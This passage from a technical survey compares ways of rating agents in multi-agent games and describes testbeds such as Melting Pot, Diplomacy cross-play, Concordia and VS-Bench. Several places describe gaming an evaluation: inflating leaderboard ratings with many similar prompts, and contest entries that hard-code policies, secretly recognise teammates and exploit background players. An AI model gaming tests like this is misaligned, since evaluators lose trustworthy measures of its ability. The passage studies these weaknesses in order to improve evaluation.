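The scores can jump after a tiny change in the results. Suppose X beats Y about 82 per cent of the time, Y beats Z equally often, and Z beats X in very slightly more than half their matches. The three form a cycle and all score 0. If X instead wins very slightly more than half its matches against Z, the cycle is broken and X gets all the weight. Y's score then drops from 0 to about −1.5, although its own results have hardly changed. With a limited number of matches, chance could decide which of these two outcomes the researcher sees.

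Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks, if one player chooses an agent and the other chooses the task on which agents score worst. Balduzzi and colleagues did this for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting human players as one agent, and the humans tied with the best programs. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that this method discards most of the data. When they applied it to eight agents on 54 games, only four games had any weight. After they added human and random play, four games again had weight, but only Breakout was among the original four.

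*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Nash averaging to a competitive game. It computes an equilibrium mixture of ten saved policies, six from the paper's own training method and four from older ones, and uses the mixture as a standard opponent. Nash averaging corrects for exact copies of a policy, but the standard opponent still depends on which distinct policies are in the pool.

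The method does not carry over to general-sum games, because their equilibria can have different payoffs. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both players sending the defector is one equilibrium, and both sending tit-for-tat is another. Against the defector, the defector scores 10, tit-for-tat 9 and the cooperator 0. Against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat and the cooperator each score 30, and the defector scores 14. The defector therefore ranks first or last depending on which equilibrium the researcher uses.

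### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks agents by how well they survive in a simple model of evolution, rather than by using equilibria. It takes a payoff table for each seat in the game and allows any number of seats and any relation between the payoffs.

Each seat has a population of $m$ individuals, which at first all use the same agent. Occasionally one individual switches to a different agent, and the others may copy it if it earns more. The new agent either takes over the population or dies out before the next switch. If it earns $\Delta$ more than the old one, the probability that it takes over is

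$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

or $1/m$ if the two earn the same. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how strongly payoffs affect copying. With 50 individuals and $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent that earns 1 point more takes over about 10 per cent of the time, one that earns the same 2 per cent of the time, and one that earns 1 point less 0.07 per cent of the time.

These probabilities describe a random walk over all combinations of agents, with one agent per seat. Each combination's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends there. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing.

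In chess, they ranked 56 snapshots of AlphaZero from different points in training. The last snapshot came first with a score of 0.39, and the runner-up scored 0.22. A snapshot from 86 per cent of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. They also applied the method to three- and four-player poker. *OpenSpiel* (2019) describes an implementation in the OpenSpiel library, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies the method to games played over many steps.

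Computing time grows with the cube of the number of combinations, which is manageable for small tables. Six seats with four possible agents for each have 4,096 combinations, but ten seats with ten possible agents for each have ten billion.

Adding a copy of an agent can change α-Rank's scores. In rock, paper, scissors, each agent has a score of 1/3 when $\alpha$ is large. Adding a second rock raises paper's score to 2/5 and leaves scissors and the two rocks with 1/5 each. Scissors' score falls because two of the three agents that might replace it are now rocks.

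α-Rank always gives a single answer, but in effect the model of evolution chooses among the equilibria. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a separate population for each seat, it gives almost the entire score to mutual defection when $\alpha$ is large. Suppose both populations use tit-for-tat. The cooperator does equally well against tit-for-tat, so it sometimes takes over one population by chance. The other population can then gain by defecting, and the first responds by defecting too. Once both defect, neither can gain by changing alone, so they almost never leave. More copies of tit-for-tat would not change this result, even though two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much as two defectors.

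### Ratings from correlated equilibria

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, extend Nash averaging to any number of players by using correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. The input is again a payoff table for each seat. A shared signal $\sigma$ recommends an agent to each player, and an agent's rating is the player's expected payoff when the signal recommends that agent:

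$$r_i(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_{-i} \mid a_i)\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$$

Because the signal can coordinate the players, this rating method works better than one based on a Nash equilibrium in games with common interests. In a battle of the sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2, the first player's two choices are rated 3 and 2. If the players randomise separately, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, both choices are worth only 1.2.

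A game usually has many such equilibria, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues recommend taking the coarse correlated equilibria in which deviating is as unattractive as possible, then choosing the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. The even spread also avoids leaving agents without a rating, which happens when the signal never recommends them.

They tested the ratings on results from the 2018–19 English Premier League football season. Liverpool beat every club except Manchester City, but City drew with Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle. Chelsea beat Palace, Palace beat Leicester, and Leicester beat Chelsea. The equilibrium gives most of its weight to clubs in this cycle and rates them as equals, although some finished in the middle of the league. These ratings are reasonable if a player can choose which club to send against a particular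 opponent, but they make less sense as a prediction of who will win the league, where each club plays all the others.

### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election in which the agents are the candidates and each task or match is a vote that ranks them by score. The votes use only the order of the scores, so a researcher can combine tasks measured in different units. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

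Lanctot and colleagues compared nine voting rules. Three of them, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries, guarantee that adding near-copies of a candidate does not change the result. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which use the margin of voters who prefer one candidate to another as the payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. The equilibrium probabilities determine the winners. To get a full ranking, researchers remove the winners and repeat the calculation with the remaining candidates.

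The guarantee covers copies of candidates but not of voters, and in a tournament the same agents can be both. Suppose each program in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma casts a vote that ranks the entrants by their scores against it. The cooperator and the defector both rank the defector above tit-for-tat, so the defector wins by two votes to one. With three copies of tit-for-tat, the defector loses by three votes to two. Lanctot and colleagues accept this kind of sensitivity because they want evaluators to be able to give some tasks more weight.

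Voting can also handle far more agents than methods that need a full payoff table. Lanctot and colleagues studied 31,049 online games of Diplomacy among 52,958 people, for whom a full seven-player table would need more than $10^{32}$ entries. They ranked the players using most of the games and tested how well each ranking predicted the order of finish in the rest. Copeland's rule, which scores players by their pairwise victories, made the fewest errors, and two versions of approval voting also did significantly better than Elo. Borda's rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking, did significantly worse.

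### Deviation ratings

Equilibrium ratings give two copies of an agent the same rating, but adding a copy can still change the ratings of the others, because the selection rule spreads the probability differently in the larger table. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, fix this by rating agents on what a player would gain by ignoring the signal. For a coarse correlated equilibrium $\sigma^*$, the rating of agent $a_i'$ is

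$$r_i(a_i') = \sum_a \sigma^*(a)\,\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big]$$

This is the player's gain from always sending $a_i'$ instead of following the signal. At an equilibrium no such gain is positive, so the best possible rating is 0.

A linear program finds the signal that makes the largest gain as small as possible. The algorithm fixes the ratings of the agents that reach this limit, then repeats the step for the remaining agents until all have ratings. Several signals may remain at the end, but they all give the same ratings, so nobody has to choose between them. Copying an agent doesn't change the ratings because it only adds a condition that the program already contains.

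In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the defector and tit-for-tat are both rated −3.32, and the cooperator is rated −6.04. The ratings are the same with three copies of tit-for-tat. They are based on a signal that pairs a cooperator with a defector in about 60 per cent of matches, with each player equally likely to take either role. In the remaining matches, it pairs two tit-for-tat players.

Two programs can tie here even if one leads to better outcomes. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, while two defectors earn 10 each. In Skyrms's stag hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare both have a deviation rating of −0.75, although players get more when they hunt stag together. The rating measures how much one player loses by insisting on a choice while the other follows the signal.

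Marris and colleagues also used the ratings to improve a population of agents. They started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random policies. Average scores and deviation ratings both moved the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game. Average payoffs still fell by about the same amount with either method.

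| Method | Unaffected by copied agents? | Works beyond two-player zero-sum games? | Must select an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | No | No | No |
| Nash averaging | Yes | No | Yes, but all have the same value |
| α-Rank | No | Yes | No, the evolutionary model decides |
| Correlated-equilibrium ratings | Copies rate equally, but other ratings can change | Yes | Yes |
| Voting methods | Three rules ignore copied candidates, but not copied voters | Yes | No, except for maximal lotteries, which use a zero-sum game |
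| Deviation ratings | Yes | Yes | No, the ratings are unique |

### Ranking language models

Researchers now apply these methods to language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people enter a prompt, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, so common kinds of prompt have more influence on the ranking. Marris and colleagues warn that someone could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that it handles well.

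One remedy is to add a third player that chooses the prompt. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does this, using equilibria that are unique and unaffected by copies. Marris and colleagues used a similar game, with tasks in place of prompts, to analyse August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. The first player's payoff is its model's score on the task minus the other model's score, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that. The third player's payoff is the absolute difference between the scores, so it gains most from tasks on which the models' scores differ most.

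Average scores and Elo gave almost identical rankings. Deviation ratings instead tied four models for first place, each of which stood out on a different task.

| Model tied for first | Task on which it stood out |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generating code |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Summarising |
| Llama 3.1 405B | A task labelled "other" |
| GPT-4o | Connections, a word-grouping puzzle |

The models are now old, but the tie shows how the method ranks specialists. A user who mainly needs code would still have to check the coding scores.

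Voting gave a clearer winner than Nash averaging on AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark that tests models as agents on eight tasks. Lanctot and colleagues found that GPT-4 came first among 25 models under every voting rule. Under Nash averaging, it tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the method put 86.5 per cent of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 was not first.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate payoff table for each context, such as a particular prompt, instead of seeking one ranking for all purposes. It trains a network to predict the equilibrium mixture of models for each context. The paper tests this on RouterBench, a collection of language models' answers to many prompts, and measures how much an opponent could gain against the predicted mixture. The RouterBench scores depend on approximate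 payoff tables, because the true ones are known only in the paper's synthetic tests.

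## Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

A tournament ranks agents by their results in games with one another. If the agents all trained together, the ranking may be a poor guide to how they would perform with unfamiliar players. Researchers test this with cross-play, which combines agents from separate training runs, or with a fixed set of players that the agents did not encounter in training. Both tests suit mixed-motive games because neither needs a definition of optimal play, but researchers still have to choose the unfamiliar players.

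### Melting Pot

Machine-learning researchers test an image classifier on pictures it did not see in training. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) applied the same principle to agents. They point out that building a new test environment is as much work as building a computer game. Changing the players in an existing game takes much less work and also creates a new test, because each player is part of the others' environment.

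In Melting Pot, a substrate is the physical part of a game, made up of its map, objects and rules. The focal population is the group of agents being tested, and the background population consists of agents the designers trained in advance to fill the other player slots. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and specifies which slots are focal. Researchers can train agents on the substrate by any method and for any length of time, but they may not train them on the scenarios, and the agents cannot learn during the test.

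The 2021 release of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, most of them mixed-motive. It also added roles, which let players in the same game have different observations and actions. Several substrates turn a payoff table into a game on a map. In the stag hunt, for example, players collect items that stand for stag or hare and then challenge each other. A player with three stag items and one hare item plays stag with a weight of 3/4.

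Suppose a scenario has $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal. Let $c_i$ be 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if it is a background player. The score is the focal per-capita return:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $R_i$ is player $i$'s return, and the expectation is over chance events in the game and the random choice of players from the two populations. The background players' returns do not count.

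In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, so the scenario tests whether a group can cope with a few newcomers. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and the focal players may have to follow their conventions. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the situation of a self-driving car maker that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic.

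Universalization mode has no background players. The tester draws one focal policy and uses a copy of it for every player, to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way. A researcher could train for this mode directly, so Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose problems rather than to test how agents handle unfamiliar partners.

### Clean Up

Clean Up is Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, the game in which players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans the river. Suppose a player misses out on 5 apples while cleaning, and its work makes 14 more grow, two for each of the seven players. The group gains 9 apples, but the cleaner ends up with 3 fewer than if it had not cleaned.

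The background players determine which behaviour earns high reward. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists nine Clean Up scenarios that contestants could practise on.

| Mode | Background players |
|---|---|
| Visitor | Altruists |
| Visitor | Players who take turns, starting with cleaning |
| Visitor | Players who take turns, starting with eating |
| Visitor | Suspicious reciprocators |
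| Resident | Free riders |
| Resident | One reciprocator |
| Resident | One nice reciprocator |
| Resident | One suspicious reciprocator |
| Resident | Two suspicious reciprocators |

A reciprocator cleans if others clean. In repeated-game terms, a nice reciprocator starts by cooperating, and a suspicious one waits for others to start. An agent that only eats should do well among altruists, but it will go hungry among suspicious reciprocators because nobody starts cleaning. An agent that only cleans will feed the free riders and eat nothing. To do well in all nine scenarios, an agent has to watch the others and adapt.

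The designers build these background players by rewarding agents for particular events, such as cleaning or eating, and then using short scripts to switch between the resulting behaviours. They test each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that does not behave as intended. Each background player therefore reflects a designer's judgement about what makes a useful test, and the mix of players can determine which agent wins.

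Suppose an agent that only eats scores 1.0 among altruists and 0 among free riders, while a more adaptable agent scores 0.7 and 0.6. With one scenario of each kind, the adaptable agent has the higher average score, 0.65 to 0.50. With three altruist scenarios for every free-rider scenario, the agent that only eats has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.675.

Leibo and colleagues accept that a ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes to the total, and they describe their own average as a simple evaluation and far from the only option. Their main answer is to use a varied collection of scenarios, which other researchers can add to and which can improve as better learning methods produce better background players. A large and varied collection makes it harder for one kind of partner to dominate the result, but researchers still have to choose the weights. They can make that choice visible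 by publishing the score for each scenario, as Leibo and colleagues did.

### Training on collective reward

Leibo and colleagues trained agents on every substrate with three algorithms: A3C, V-MPO, and OPRE, which was designed for multi-agent games. Each agent trained for a billion steps. The researchers also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm, in which players shared their rewards, so every agent learned to maximise the group's average return.

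The results were rescaled so that the worst agent in each scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst was often an agent that acted at random, and the best was often an "exploiter", an A3C agent trained on the test scenario itself. An exploiter is an approximate best response to the background players, much like the trained responders that researchers use to estimate exploitability.

Exploiters did not always get the highest scores. In some competitive games, the background players were too strong for a beginner to learn from, whereas agents trained through self-play had faced opponents that improved at the same pace. In Clean Up, the exploiters failed because each one learned to maximise only its own reward. A score of 1 therefore means the best result among the agents tested, which may be well below the best possible.

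V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C, but the three scored similarly in mixed-motive games. The prosocial versions did worse than the selfish ones overall. In the stag hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, a version of the battle of the sexes, prosocial A3C and OPRE did about as well as the selfish versions in training but scored closer to random in the test scenarios. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them, a weakness that training returns alone would not have revealed.

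Sharing rewards can also make learning harder. In a group of seven, most of an agent's reward depends on the other six, so it is hard to tell which of its own actions helped. An agent may even learn to do nothing because its partners earn enough for everyone.

In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random, because they learn from the group's average reward. In the earlier example, a spell of cleaning leaves a selfish agent 3 apples worse off but raises the group's average by 9/7, or about 1.3 apples. Collective reward can solve a problem that selfish learners fail to solve and still produce agents that are easy to exploit. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and generosity according to the situation.

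Universalization mode, in which one policy fills every seat, exposed another weakness. In a substrate where players keep two cycles of chemical reactions running, OPRE did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in this mode. Some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest. Melting Pot deliberately penalises this by drawing each focal player independently, so a group may end up with three cleaners and no harvesters. Agents can still divide the work if they agree on roles during the episode.

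Some researchers use Melting Pot's substrates without its test scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trains and evaluates agents on four of the games and gives every player the sum of all rewards. The games become fully cooperative, and the agents play only with familiar partners. A good result is therefore evidence of teamwork, but not of how agents treat strangers with their own interests.

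### Whose return counts

The focal per-capita return averages the focal agents' rewards, regardless of how they are distributed, and ignores the background players' rewards. Suppose five focal agents play Clean Up with two background players. In one population, two focal agents clean and earn 20 each, while the other three focal agents and both background players earn 100 each. In another population, the focal agents drive the background players away from the apples and earn 80 each, while the background players earn nothing.

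| Focal population | Focal average | Background average | Total for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates the visitors | 68 | 100 | 540 |
| Drives them away | 80 | 0 | 400 |

The aggressive population scores higher, although the seven players earn less in total. The score is also an average, so the tolerant population, whose cleaners earn 20 and harvesters 100, scores the same as one in which all five agents earn 68.

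Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal return because it works in every substrate, whereas the total for all players is always zero in a zero-sum game. They recommend secondary measures when a researcher wants to know whether agents are suitable for practical use. One is the average return of the background players, as a rough guide to how the agents might affect people. Another is how equally the background players' returns are distributed:

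$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|r_i - r_j|}{2n\sum_i r_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of background players and $r_i$ is player $i$'s return, with negative returns counted as zero. $Q$ is 1 if all returns are equal and $1/n$ if one player gets everything. For returns of 10, 20 and 30, $Q$ is 0.78.

The prosocial agents that did badly on the main score do better on these measures. Leibo and colleagues found that background players usually earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, and that their returns usually became no less equal. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a cooperative partner to exploit. Whether prosocial training is a success therefore depends on whose returns the researcher cares about, the agents' or the background players'.

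### The 2023 contest

Melting Pot's code is public, so its ban on training against the background players relies on researchers' honesty. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used hidden scenarios instead. It had four substrates, including Clean Up and a prisoner's dilemma. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the entries on 51 hidden ones.

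The contest scored agents on a scale where 0 is the worst result among the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines and 1 is the best. Seventy-three teams submitted agents in the first phase, and 23 took part in the final evaluation, where eight beat the best baseline. For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could revise their entries, so the scenarios were not completely hidden. Teams could not see the background players or their code.

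The winner used hard-coded policies for the contest's particular substrates, according to *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), so it still did not need a general ability to cooperate. The contest's appendix describes such a set of policies from Team Marlshmallows, one of the top six teams. In Clean Up, the team's agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others harvest apples. A cleaner moves to the apples if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or if enough other players are in the water, and returns to the river when it can find no apples.

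In a substrate called Territory, where players earn reward by claiming walls, the team's agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and beams. Any neighbour that does not perform the sequence must be a background player. The agents later break through walls to take more territory, and they attack the background players they can reach. Southampton's programs used a similar trick in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament. The contest banned messages between agents but allowed them to signal through their actions.

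The appendix also describes a Clean Up scenario in which the background players clean if a focal agent starts cleaning. The focal agents line up to recognise each other, get the background players to clean, and then eat apples themselves. This raises the focal return but leaves the background players with the work. Trivedi and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals while promoting everyone's welfare, but doing so may not earn the agent the highest return.

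They define welfare as the sum of all players' returns, and say they chose this for simplicity, not to take a position on how to combine players' interests. Alternatives would be Nash welfare, the product of the returns, and Rawlsian welfare, the return of the worst-off player. The ranking uses only the focal players' average return. In the appendix, they compare this average with the background players' returns and conclude that cooperation needs more than one measure.

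Tešić and colleagues later asked which abilities lay behind the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or following conventions. The reanalysis kept seven of these demands, all of which went with lower scores. For each entry, it estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$ and a base rate $\rho$ that applies when a demand is absent. The predicted score in scenario $i$ is

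$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{i,j}, \qquad \lambda_{i,j} = \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if demand } j \text{ is present}\\ \rho & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, but some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leading entries exploited a weakness in the evaluation by gaining much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

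The formula allows a milder explanation, in which a high base rate $\rho$ may only show that an entry is good at the game. A higher base rate also raises the predicted score in scenarios that require cooperation. The predicted score is $\rho^7$ for a scenario with none of the seven demands and $\rho^6\theta_j$ for a scenario with one. If $\rho$ rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the first score rises from 0.48 to 0.70, and the second, with an ability $\theta_j$ of 0.5, rises from 0.27 to 0.37. Tešić and colleagues also mention general competence as a possible reason. They recommend clearer labels and more scenarios for each demand, since some demands appeared too rarely to separate the entries.

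Hiding the background players prevented teams from learning the habits of particular opponents. Teams could still write rules for the four known maps, and Melting Pot is not meant to test agents on unfamiliar maps. The organisers planned to publish all the scenarios after the contest, so a later contest would need new ones.

### One against six in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. In the no-press version, the players cannot talk. If the game ends in a draw, player $i$, who has $C_i$ centres, scores

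$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Under sum-of-squares scoring in Diplomacy, a player with 10 centres who draws with two players on 12 each scores 100/388, or 26 per cent. The scores always add up to 100 per cent, but players still need temporary allies. An order to support another player's attack works only if it exactly matches that attack, so two allies who expect different attacks both fail, even if either plan would have worked had they agreed on it.

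*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* tests how agents with different training play together. It places one agent of one type among six copies of another, then reverses the roles. If all seven play equally well, each should score one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent. In a two-player zero-sum match, one side's result determines the other's, but here the two arrangements separately test how an agent does as a lone outsider and how a group of its copies deals with one.

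The main agent, DORA, learned entirely from self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players with an average score of 78 per cent. DipNet and SearchBot learned from records of human games. SearchBot ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on a Diplomacy website, according to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. A fourth agent started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. The table gives the lone agent's average score.

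| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-initialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialised | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA and SearchBot each do worse than the other players when they are the only agent of their type, as a hare hunter does among stag hunters. A lone SearchBot scores only 1.1 per cent among six DORAs. A lone DORA scores 11.0 per cent among six SearchBots, which is less than an equal share, while the SearchBots average 14.8 per cent each. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would have picked a clear winner, but the choice would have depended on the test.

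A general weakness against human-like play cannot be the whole explanation for DORA's difficulties, because two DORA agents trained by the same method from different random seeds also did badly in a cross-play test. One scored 7.5 per cent against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2 per cent when the roles were reversed. Both scores are well below an equal share, although neither agent had learned from people. Each run probably settled on its own conventions, one of the many equilibria that such a game can have. The test compared only two runs, so it does not show how often this happens.

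A strong agent can do well even when its partners follow unfamiliar conventions. A lone DORA scored well above an equal share among six DipNets. The human-initialised agent beat SearchBot in both arrangements, and its human starting point seems to have kept its conventions close enough to SearchBot's. But it did very badly among six DORAs, and DORA did just as badly among six copies of it. Self-play made the human-initialised agent much better at playing Diplomacy with human-like players, but not with every kind of player.

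*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) discusses a method for agents that will play with people. As the agent searches for a good move, it is penalized for departing from a model of human play. The paper describes earlier work in which such agents predicted human moves at least as well as agents trained only to imitate people, and played much better. The penalty keeps the agent close to one set of conventions, but the method requires a large record of games from the people the agent will meet.

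### Concordia

Language models start with extensive knowledge of human conventions, so they might cope better with strangers. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues tested this in a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). In Concordia, an open-source simulator, agents read descriptions of their situation and write the actions they will attempt. A game master program, which also uses a language model, determines what happens next. The contest had five substrates.

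| Substrate | Situation |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends prefer different pubs but want to meet, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers can strike for higher wages or keep working and get paid |
| State Formation | Elders from two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the stag hunt or Chicken |

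Every entry used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one. Teams wrote only the surrounding program, which could manage an agent's memory, do calculations and choose the model's prompts. Entrants could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 hidden ones with different places, times and background players. As in Melting Pot, the agents being tested were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

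Smith and colleagues answered the objection about welfare with a general protocol that avoids comparing one player's reward with another's. It labels behaviour as cooperative or uncooperative in advance and scores an agent by the share of players that end up cooperating. The contest itself used individual returns. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides, and added some with uncooperative partners to see whether agents could protect themselves. This design makes individual return a better guide to cooperation, provided the organisers correctly judged which behaviour earns high returns.

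Twenty-five teams submitted final entries. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible in each scenario and 1 the highest, and the average was 0.426. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Agents lost track of their goals, made selfish choices or did not follow the strategy in their own code. The underlying model sometimes produced no meaningful answer.

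The organisers labelled the skills each scenario required before the contest began. When a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of these skills lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios test cooperation as intended. But with only 14 hidden scenarios, it is hard to separate the effect of a skill from whatever else made a scenario difficult.

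Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that entries may have overfitted to the public scenarios, so the low average does not necessarily reflect the limits of language models. The average also comes from a single small model that was already modest in 2024, so it is weak evidence about models available in late 2026.

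The final round was a cross-play test in which the five leading entries and the rational agent played with each other. The rankings changed considerably.

| Agent | Elo with the organisers' background players | Elo in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
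| Rational agent | 1477 | 1459 |

The entry that led the first round came last in the second, below the baseline rational agent. Its first-round rating implies a 65 per cent chance of outscoring that agent, and its final rating implies 46 per cent. The five entries were close together in the first round, so chance may explain some of the change in their order, but it less easily explains a fall from first place to below the baseline. The new partners probably contributed to that fall.

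The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, was the entry whose first-round rank depended most obviously on the ranking method. It came fourth by Elo, eighth under one of the voting rules and thirteenth under an experimental method that treats every run as a separate vote. In the final round, where the field was smaller and the partners were other entries, it ranked first under Elo and all three voting rules.

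### Mixed-motive games in VS-Bench

*VS-Bench*, which also tests models on MPE, includes three mixed-motive games that models play from images and text. In Coin Dilemma, players collect coins and can gain at the other's expense. In Monster Hunt, a version of the stag hunt, a player can safely eat apples alone or join the other player to defeat a monster. Battle of the Colors adapts the battle of the sexes. Scores use the same scale as MPE, from 0 for random play to 100 for the reference agent.

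The table lists the eight models, out of fifteen, with the highest average scores across the three games. All fifteen are now old. The scores come from the version presented at the CVPR 2026 conference.

| Model | Coin Dilemma | Monster Hunt | Battle of the Colors | Average of the three | Average of all ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 33.1 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 23.9 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −9.6 | 21.5 | 33.8 | 15.2 | 23.2 |
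| o3 | −0.4 | 24.0 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.8 | 11.2 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.6 | 19.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 18.1 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 0.7 | 17.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 19.6 | −0.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | −0.4 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

The other seven models averaged between 0.1 and 2.1 in the mixed-motive games. o3 came first and UI-TARS-1.5 fifth across all ten games in the benchmark, but UI-TARS-1.5 was clearly ahead in the mixed-motive games. Twenty-six human participants averaged 62.7 over the ten games, twice o3's average.

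A model can predict its partner's moves well and still score poorly in these games. In Coin Dilemma, o3 predicted the other player's next move 59.2 per cent of the time, against 25.4 per cent for random guessing, yet its return was slightly worse than that of random play. It was good at collecting coins but played more selfishly than InternVL3-78B, a weaker open model that scored 5.0 by cooperating. In Monster Hunt, the stronger reasoning models tended to eat apples alone, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B more often took the risk of hunting the monster with the other player.

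Telling o3 to be either self-interested or cooperative changed its behaviour and scores considerably. The return in such a game therefore measures a model's disposition as well as its skill, and a sentence in the prompt can change that disposition. Two laboratories may get different scores for the same model, with the same game and partners, if their instructions differ.

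## Which reference algorithms the toolkits supply

Researchers who develop a learning algorithm need older ones to compare it with. A toolkit can save them work by supplying reference implementations, usually called baselines, along with the games and a scoring method. Without these, each laboratory builds its own opponents and its own versions of the older algorithms, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

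### The 2024 complaint

Li and colleagues named nine platforms that mix cooperation and competition: MPE, MAgent, Hide-and-Seek, DMLab2D, Arena, SMARTS, Neural MMO, PettingZoo and MATE. They accepted that several of these include fully competitive games, but objected that the platforms lacked "carefully designed evaluation toolkits as well as extensive baselines for competitive MARL algorithms" (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). They also said that algorithm libraries such as EPyMARL and MARLlib mainly support cooperative games.

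Zihan Ding, a co-author, repeated the complaint word for word in a doctoral thesis two years later (Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*). The thesis lists the same platforms, so it is not evidence that anyone checked them again in 2026.

Researchers complain about weak baselines in published comparisons as well as missing tools. The baselines are often weak because nobody tuned them properly, so comparisons could be misleading even if a toolkit supplied every well-known algorithm.

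### How the competitive algorithms work

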